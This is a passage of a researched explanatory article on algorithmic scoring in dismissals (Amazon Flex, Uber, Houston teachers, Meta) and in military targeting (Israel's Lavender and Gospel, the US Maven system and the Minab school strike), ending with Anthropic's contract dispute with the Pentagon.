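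The system recorded the undelivered parcels but not the locked gates. Normandin supplied the missing evidence, and Amazon rejected his appeal on 28 October in an email that did not directly answer his points. Amazon told Neddra Lira, a school bus driver in Texas, on 1 October that she was one of its best delivery partners, then dropped her the next day. She never found out why. Her final refusal came on the same day as Normandin's and was signed with the same name. One employee may have handled both appeals carefully, but neither driver could tell whether that had happened.

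Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon knew the system would make mistakes and decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace. Staff who reviewed cases were usually in a hurry because they had their own performance targets. Amazon replied that it investigates every appeal and that the drivers' stories were anecdotal. Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dropped them, so its reporting cannot show how often this happens. Amazon could have found out by having someone properly check a sample of appeals.

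Amazon also publicly acknowledges closing the accounts of drivers who repeatedly use bots to grab delivery slots before anyone else can. Amazon Flex's *How we’re helping delivery partners schedule work by removing bots* says the company warns the account's owner first and removes repeat offenders, and had done so for thousands of accounts. Amazon also shows a short puzzle to drivers whose behaviour looks automated, and anyone who solves it can carry on. The puzzle is a simple way to check whether the software is right before anybody loses work, but no similar check existed for drivers who met a locked gate.

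### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber's dispute with its drivers led to a major European ruling on dismissal by software. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud and told them the decision was final. The drivers argued that this breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the process as Uber described it. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. On paper, two members of Uber's risk team then had to examine each case, and Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond what the software had flagged.

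In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's review of three of the four drivers was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The ruling overturned a lower court's decision, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers in London. TaxiPoint reported that the reviewers worked in Kraków and that the court noted Uber had not made their qualifications clear. They had not spoken to the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber could not point to any case in which its risk team had talked to a driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation.

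The fourth driver lost his case because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

The Dutch court expected Uber to show that its reviewers had made a difference. The Nuremberg judges in the credit-score case put the burden of proof on the borrower instead. If the Dutch court had put it on the three drivers, they would probably have failed too, since they could not know what happened in Kraków.

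The ruling was about how Uber made its decisions. It did not establish whether the drivers had cheated, and it provides little evidence of Uber's error rate. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the case, had seen over 1,000 drivers since 2018 who said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud, though drivers who had committed fraud might say the same.

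### The right to an explanation, and its limit

On the same day, the court ruled in two related cases about drivers' access to their data, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses all three rulings. The companies had to tell drivers which factors an automated decision took into account and roughly how much each one counted. They could withhold some details as trade secrets, but could not refuse to give any explanation at all.

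Uber did not comply in full. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had described the human review again and said nothing useful about the automated part. This is one side's account, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same penalties.

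Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reported that Uber had given another driver an adequate explanation. The company told him that a rule compared the rides he completed with the cancelled rides for which he collected a fee, and that he had collected too many of those fees in a short time. A driver who knows this can respond to it. For example, he might be able to show that he was waiting outside a station where passengers often give up and take a train.

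Metikoš points out a weakness in the rulings, which limit the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A company that adds a real reviewer therefore no longer has to explain the score, even if the reviewer relied on it heavily. The fourth Uber driver was in this position. He had an interview, which the other three would have wanted, but the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused him information.

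The dispute has since moved to pay. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a Dutch class action in which a foundation representing drivers claims that Uber's software unlawfully sets what drivers earn and which rides they are offered. EU legislators have written a directive under which only a human may decide to close a platform worker's account.

### The Houston teachers and the secret formula

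A worker who cannot see how a score was calculated may be unable to contest it, even with a good lawyer and a sympathetic judge. The clearest example is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, which a federal court in Texas considered in 2017.

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS uses pupils' earlier test results to estimate how well they should do, then compares this with how they actually did. If a class does worse than expected, its teacher gets a low score. The district used these scores to help decide whose contracts to end.

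SAS kept its formula secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to. The teachers' expert had much more access to the system than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores.

Suppose the district's records list three pupils in a teacher's class who had moved to another school. She knows her pupils, so she can spot the mistake, but she cannot show how much it lowered her score or whether the correct score would have saved her job. The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, partly because correcting one could change everyone else's.

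Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected several of the teachers' claims but let them go to trial on the most important one, that the district was denying them due process. Under the Constitution, a public employer must give someone with a legal right to keep their job a fair chance to contest the reasons for taking it away. A teacher who cannot check her score does not have that chance, even if the score is accurate. Smith did not think SAS had to reveal its formula, since a public body could respect the secret and stop using the scores to dismiss people.

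The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to end a teacher's contract as long as the teacher could not verify them.

The Amsterdam court required Uber to explain its decisions, while the Houston court let the scoring method stay secret but barred its use to dismiss anyone. The Houston approach may protect workers better when a model is too complicated to explain, but it rests on a constitutional guarantee that binds only public employers, so it would not have helped the workers in Baltimore.

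### The Meta layoffs

The most prominent recent case concerns office workers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, which decided in 2026 to lay off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff. In July, 26 of them sued in California. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Meta chose whom to lay off with the help of AI systems, keystroke monitoring, performance rankings and dashboards showing how much each employee used AI. All 26 had taken protected leave, for reasons such as illness or a new baby.

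Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that the layoff list was not drawn up by managers who knew the work. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions and that the claims have no merit.

Both could be partly right. Suppose two engineers each finish ten tasks per week worked, but one is on parental leave for 13 of the 26 weeks that count. The software counts 130 tasks for her and 260 for her colleague. If a manager chooses whom to lay off from a list sorted by that total, a person has made the decision, but the engineer who took leave will still be near the bottom of the list. The employer could avoid this by dividing each total by the number of weeks that person worked. The plaintiffs' main complaint is that Meta made no such allowance for leave, and the company could be liable for that regardless of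 who drew up the list.

The claim that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off is so far only an allegation. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, Judge William Orrick declined to block the layoffs but did not decide who was right. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reported that he saw "serious questions" in the case. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he left open the possibility of a later order once he had evidence about the criteria and systems Meta used.

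### Managers who ask a chatbot

Managers can also use AI in dismissals without their employer buying anything. In June 2025 Resume Builder, a company that helps people write résumés, commissioned an online survey of 1,342 US managers. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it in decisions about the people who reported to them. Of the managers who used it in such decisions, 64% used it to help with dismissals, or about 39% of all the managers surveyed. ChatGPT was the most popular tool.

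This is far above the OECD's 14%, but the two surveys asked about different things. The OECD asked which tools a firm provides, so its figure would not include a manager who describes an employee to ChatGPT and asks whether to dismiss them. The firm may not know that the manager did this.

The Resume Builder figures probably overstate how much power managers have delegated to AI. Using AI for a dismissal could mean asking it to choose whom to dismiss or to make a letter sound kinder. About 21% of the managers who used AI in this way said they often or always let it make decisions without human input, but the survey also asked about tasks such as training plans, so this is not the share who let it dismiss people. Even so, consulting a chatbot about a dismissal is worrying, because it has only the manager's account and keeps no list of warnings that the employee could later ask to see.

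### The federal staff cuts of 2025

The evidence is even weaker for the US government's staff cuts. In February 2025 Wired reported that engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, were modifying AutoRIF, a decades-old program that helps agencies plan layoffs. *Seems a bit DOGE-y* (Kunkler, 2025) warned that an algorithm might fire federal workers. However, the reports did not establish what the engineers had changed or whether they had added any AI.

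The original AutoRIF is closer to a calculator that helps rank employees under federal rules, based on their type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. A former government personnel official told Wired, as Raw Story relayed, that official guidance requires staff to confirm the data by hand and lets employees examine the resulting lists. Someone whose record leaves out four years of service can find the mistake and show how it affected their ranking, which the Houston teachers could not do.

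DOGE used AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs to select contracts to cancel, not staff to dismiss. The engineer who wrote the code told ProPublica that people reviewed every contract before the department ended it. Many people inside the department said they could not tell who had made the final decisions.

### Why courts have said more about dismissal

Courts have examined automated discipline and dismissal more closely than automated hiring. The Amsterdam judges looked at what Uber's reviewers had done and found it inadequate, whereas the rulings in the Workday lawsuit have mostly been about who can sue and on what grounds.

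Part of the reason is that people know when they lose a job. They also know what work they did, so they can say that the gate was locked, whereas an applicant would have to compare themselves with hundreds of strangers. A dismissed worker can also put a figure on the lost wages, while an applicant might not have got the job anyway.

This does not explain everything, because the Flex drivers also knew what had happened and had a contract with Amazon. That contract required arbitration, which few thought worth paying $200 for. The Uber drivers won under data protection law, which also covers job applicants and does not depend on being an employee. That was fortunate, since the Amsterdam appeal court refused in January 2026 to treat Uber drivers as employees as a group (Eurofound, 2026).

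Unions supported both the Uber drivers and the Houston teachers. A union can pay for experts, and it hears from enough members to notice when many have the same problem. Rejected applicants have no such organisation. Derek Mobley sued Workday on his own, and more than two years passed before the court allowed other applicants to be notified of the case and join it.

In the United States, a private employer can usually dismiss most employees for any reason that is not specifically illegal, and dismissing someone over an inaccurate score is not illegal in itself. The Meta employees are therefore suing over leave and disability instead of the accuracy of their scores. If the software in Baltimore miscounted a worker's scans and he lost his job, he would usually have to show something more than the error, such as discrimination or retaliation, for a court to help him.

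## Lists of people to attack: Israel's systems in Gaza

If an army's software wrongly marks someone as a militant, that person is much worse off than a driver or job applicant with an unfair score. They will probably never learn about the rating, and nobody can reverse a strike.

Target nomination means proposing a person, place or object for attack. A commander then approves or rejects the strike, and a pilot or drone operator fires if it is approved. Nobody has shown that software approved strikes or fired weapons by itself in Gaza. People disagree about how far software controlled nomination, and whether anyone checked the proposed targets before a commander approved the strike.

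The war began in October 2023, after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel and killed around 1,200 people. Gaza's health authorities have since counted more than 73,000 Palestinians killed (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*).

### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

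Lavender rates people by the same reasoning as a credit score. Abraham's sources said it learned what known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, had in common, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. It then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as possible targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm this in an article last updated in October 2026. The IDF (2024) say they first used the system in an operation in 2021, and that it combines data from many sources to suggest objects an analyst should examine for military links. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report described it as generating targets "almost automatically".

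"Where's Daddy?" tracks people already marked and alerts officers when one of them enters the family home. It does not assess whether anyone is a militant.

Other reporting supports this outline. Goodfriend's own sources confirmed the three tools to her for the London Review of Books. In September 2026 the documentary *‘NAZA’* added testimony from 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, whom Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed over three years. This evidence is not fully independent, because Abraham had already published some of the testimony in his earlier reports, and some of the 24 may be among the original six.

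### From a rating to a strike

Suppose Lavender gives a 30-year-old man in Khan Younis a rating of 84. He goes on the list if officers have set the threshold at 80, but not if they have set it at 90.

An officer then checked the nomination but did not have to examine the intelligence behind the rating. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target in the first weeks of the war, mainly to confirm the target was a man. This could catch some errors, since the groups' fighters are men, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian whose data looked similar.

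"Where's Daddy?" sends an alert when a man on the list comes home, usually at night. Officers choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians will die. For junior militants, they typically used unguided bombs, which can destroy a whole house. One officer said you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*.

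Software also helped estimate civilian deaths. Abraham describes a calculation that took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. If 12 people had lived there and a third of the residents seemed to have left, the estimate would be eight, even if all 12 had stayed and taken in relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, including one that tracks evacuations through mobile phones, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

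If a commander approves, an aircraft bombs the house. The man may have left again by then. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target turned out not to have been there at all.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took a full working day, 100 analysts would need more than a year. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, called this problem a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Lavender could help the army find targets faster, but approving them faster required the army to check less.

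### What a 10% error rate means

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, Abraham's sources said. The army had checked a random sample of several hundred by hand, found about 10% wrongly marked, and then approved wide use of the system.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Because the sample had 300 people, the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. If each of the 3,700 lived with five other people, another 18,500 were at risk because someone in their home was listed by mistake.

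These are numbers of people exposed to attack, not people killed. No public record shows how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, and officers may have removed some of the people listed by mistake. The 10% error rate could also be too low, because army intelligence judged who counted as a militant. If its files wrongly identified someone as a militant, it would have counted that person as a correct match in the sample.

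The threshold also affects the error rate. People near it resemble known militants less than those at the top of the list, so lowering it usually adds a larger share of civilians. If officers lowered it enough to add 20,000 people, 40% of them civilians, the list would grow by about half. The number of people wrongly marked would more than triple, from 3,700 to 11,700, without any change to the program.

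One of Abraham's sources said that the army at times used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A 10% error rate measured under one definition is weak evidence of the list's accuracy when the definition changes.

Armies can measure a model's performance again while they use it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

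### The military's reply

In April 2024 the IDF said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the statement, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The IDF also said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

In its later article, the IDF says that an analyst must investigate any suggestion from the Gospel and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. It also says that being in the Lavender database is not sufficient grounds for an attack, and that an operational commander makes the final decision on each strike after an assessment of the expected civilian harm.

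After the documentary's release, a military official told i24NEWS that a strike has seven stages (*IDF*, 2026). Analysts gather intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it. Other staff then plan the strike, lawyers review it, and a commander decides. Further surveillance can still lead to a cancellation, and another unit reviews the outcome. The official argued that the people in the film had worked only in the first stage, so they could not know whether later stages had changed or stopped a strike.

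This is a good objection to some of the testimony. An analyst who estimated that a strike would kill 40 people might never learn that planners chose a smaller bomb or waited until the neighbours had left.

It is weaker on identity. Lawyers and commanders mostly weigh the value of killing a militant against the harm to people nearby, and they rely on intelligence to establish that the man is a militant. If the intelligence is wrong, they can follow the rules from then on and still kill the wrong person. The identification depends on the first two stages, and the official places the witnesses in the first.

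The official's description also conflicts with some testimony. According to Abraham and Szor, one intelligence officer knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their normal lives, and he gave the clearance to bomb them. Perhaps he only confirmed that the target was at home and a commander approved the strike, but then the statement that he gave the clearance would need explaining.

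### Rules on paper and practice in the war

The military's reply and the witnesses' accounts could both be partly true, because most of the reply describes what its directives require, while the witnesses describe what officers did. Officers under pressure can spend 20 seconds on an independent examination that a directive requires. Uber's protocols similarly differed from the work of its reviewers in Kraków.

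The dispute over how many civilian deaths the army permitted may also be partly about wording. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. For a strike on a senior commander, the army sometimes authorised killing more than 100. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the military's denial that its directives ever automatically authorised a fixed number.

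The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that witnesses had confused permission with an authorization threshold, above which a more senior commander must approve the strike. The difference may be small in practice. If an officer can approve a strike expected to kill up to 20 civilians without asking anyone, and almost never refuses one, the threshold works as an allowance of 20 deaths. The number of strikes officers refused would show whether this was the case. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* also refers to an IDF formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, though it adds that the formula was never meant to lead to automatic approval.

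Witnesses say Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants, while the military says it merely organises files. Both claims cannot be true, because a database that only organised files would not have a 10% error rate in the sense the witnesses meant. The military also maintains that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The IDF could answer that an analyst must first confirm that the person belongs to Hamas, but witnesses described reviews that lasted about 20 seconds.

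Outsiders cannot inspect the model, the list or the army's sample. The witnesses are anonymous, and the military says the film-makers did not put their allegations to it before release. The military's replies have not been entirely consistent. On 11 September 2026 the IDF said nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the army. Two weeks later the official told i24NEWS which stage they had worked in, while acknowledging that the military had not seen the full film. He may have inferred the stage from press coverage.

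More witnesses may be hard to find. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that the army's chief of staff promised to examine legal action against the film and those involved in it.

The army could resolve much of the dispute with its own records. For a random sample of strikes from the first weeks, it would need each target's rating, the threshold that day, how long the analyst had the file open and which other sources the analyst consulted. It would also need to know how often analysts rejected Lavender's nominations. If they rejected close to 10%, and most of those rejections were correct, the military's account would look much stronger.

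### Legal analysis and investigations

The laws of war require an army to do what is feasible to verify that its target is military. They also prohibit an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the IDF's rules, a member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target even at home. The laws of war do not require zero civilian deaths or zero mistakes, so a 10% error rate is not automatically illegal. Much depends on whether the army could have checked more carefully.

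The army sometimes has little time to check targets. During the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, a vehicle carrying hostages and soldiers got stuck, and the army had minutes to save them. Military sources told The Jerusalem Post that this time pressure led to more mistakes affecting civilians. A strike on a junior militant at home is usually much less urgent. Once "Where's Daddy?" signals that he is home, the army may have only a few hours before he goes out again, but an analyst can investigate who he is days earlier.

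Legal analysts disagree about how much importance to give the software. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the Israeli academics Mimran and Dahan, who consider it only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that found that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law.

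In August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the war, over the killings of five-year-old Hind Rajab and her family and of 15 Palestinian paramedics. It had completed reviews of 150 incidents, according to the Associated Press article *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026). Both investigations concern what soldiers did in those incidents, so neither will establish how the army put names on its lists.

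### How much harm came from the software

An internal Israeli database provides only indirect evidence on this question. In 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that by May the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants. The 83% figure comes from comparing that count with all reported deaths. It could be too high if the army killed militants it never identified, and it covers all attacks, including those that did not involve Lavender.

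Even a list that contained only militants could produce such a percentage. If 100 strikes each kill one militant and five other people, 83% of the dead are civilians. If 10 of the 100 targets were not militants after all, the share rises to 85%. In this example, misidentification adds 10 civilians to the 500 who would have died anyway. Most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb people at home and accept the deaths of those around them.

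Even so, the software matters because it also affects the number of strikes. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, notes that this was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was roughly three times as high. He argues that Israel's leaders wanted destruction on a scale the old procedures could not sustain, and that AI supplied the targets. "Where's Daddy?" had a similar effect, since officers could hardly have monitored thousands of homes manually.

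Ben Daniel's best evidence partly undermines his conclusion. He cites an Israeli newspaper account in which, about two days into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved. "I don't care about targets," he replied, and told the chief of staff to bring down buildings. This suggests that a shortage of targets was holding the army back, but also that Netanyahu was willing to bomb without them, and that if he had got his way, a lack of software might not have saved many people.

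The film-makers conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional, which the IDF categorically deny. Either way, commanders and politicians chose the threshold, the length of the check and the number of civilian deaths they would accept. A limit of one expected civilian death for a junior militant would have ruled out most strikes on family homes, even with the same software and 37,000 names.

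## Choosing targets at speed: the Maven system in the Iran war

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, puts every step of an attack on one screen, from spotting a target to ordering the strike. The United States relied on it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The known uses of Maven in Iran mostly concerned places and equipment, such as radar stations and missile batteries, whereas Lavender rated people in Gaza.

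### From a yellow box to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but left the following year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the current system works.

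Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher beside a road. Maven combines the image with drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in pictures, finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.

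An officer who wants to attack the launcher selects the box. Maven then proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons. The officer can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. The officer chooses one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the result.

Staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, which leaves 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend 33 times as long on the same targets, or study 33 times as many targets for the same time each. Commanders decide which happens when they decide how many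 targets they want.

Palantir began adding language models in late 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude. Officers can question the system in ordinary language and ask it to suggest courses of action. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have it list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. CSIS cites a book about the project in which an unnamed US official estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate does not cover accuracy.

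Officially, people check the labels, select the target, choose the weapon and order the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, has said humans make the final decisions about what to strike. In a video briefing on 11 March, he said AI tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in US military history.

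So each person did the work of about 100. But the exercise involved no real civilians, and the comparison measured efficiency, not how often either cell would have picked the wrong building.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has improved a great deal since then, so its accuracy is probably higher now, but these figures still show why the analyst's check of each label matters.

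Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, the vendor, says that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS relied on that figure to estimate a current total of roughly 80,000. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

### Review time for 1,000 targets a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, and called all of them legitimate military targets. But Klare notes that news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

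A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The time available to review each one depends on how many people share the work. The figures in the table apply if the reviewers work around the clock without breaks, one person reviews each target, and all the reviewing happens on the day of the strikes.

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
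| 20, as in the exercise | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to look at every target, each person on a team of 20 would have less than ten minutes per target. A single senior officer who had to approve every target would have 86 seconds for each.

These figures can't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets in Iran. Planners prepare many targets months or years before a war, so most reviews of the first day's targets may have taken place then. An officer may also approve several buildings on one base together. The 20 seconds reported for Lavender came from someone who did the checking, whereas these figures are only calculations.

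More time doesn't necessarily help either. A reviewer could spend nearly five hours on a target and learn nothing if every source repeats the same outdated record.

### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

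On the first morning of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts are higher, including Iranian state media's report of 168 children and 14 adults dead.

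President Trump at first blamed Iran. But Iranian state media showed fragments of a Tomahawk missile at the site, and ProPublica pointed out that the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The military opened a formal investigation.

The investigators' findings reached CENTCOM in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the military then needed more time because the failures went back years. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, so the UN mission's findings were the most recent official ones. Public knowledge of the American investigation comes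 from people who described it to reporters.

Their accounts agree that the central mistake was relying on outdated data. Officers at CENTCOM set the target coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst's note was overlooked and that the military's systems did not share information with each other. Bloomberg's sources said specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

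### What Maven contributed

AI's role in the school strike is less clear. In March, CENTCOM declined to comment on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime". Former military officials gave Semafor a similar account, summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Early reports had blamed Claude, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role.

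In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. People involved in the internal review said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it among the sites for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

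These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have passed on a mistake that people had left in the database. There is no good evidence that AI chose the target by itself, but Bloomberg's sources contradict the claim that AI had nothing to do with it.

The school might have survived if Maven had left it off the list and staff were simply working through the recommendations. But planners using the same records without Maven would also have seen the school recorded as an IRGC facility next to a base they intended to attack, and might well have listed it themselves. Correcting the record would very probably have saved the school in either case, so I would put more weight on the error in the record than on Maven's recommendation.

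Maven's speed may still have mattered. It cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, and a slower process gives people more chances to look at a recent photograph. But the record had been wrong for about ten years, and nobody had fixed it.

Maven seems to have made a clearer difference in an earlier strike, near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers on their way home and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Although the commander decided to attack, the three men would probably have got home safely if Maven had not detected the vehicle.

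The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi finds no evidence for supporters' claim that Maven has reduced civilian harm. But a rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted AI doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the amount and location of bombing can change at the same time.

After Minab, CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software could help by comparing every old record with recent images and sending the doubtful ones to an analyst. Such a check might have detected the fence in Minab. It would help less if staff began to assume that any target the program didn't flag was safe to attack.

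### The contract dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Claude was part of Maven at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

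In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. For example, an agency that may lawfully read one person's public posts could use a model to read and cross-reference everybody's. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

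The Pentagon held that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a company from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

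Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum behind the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

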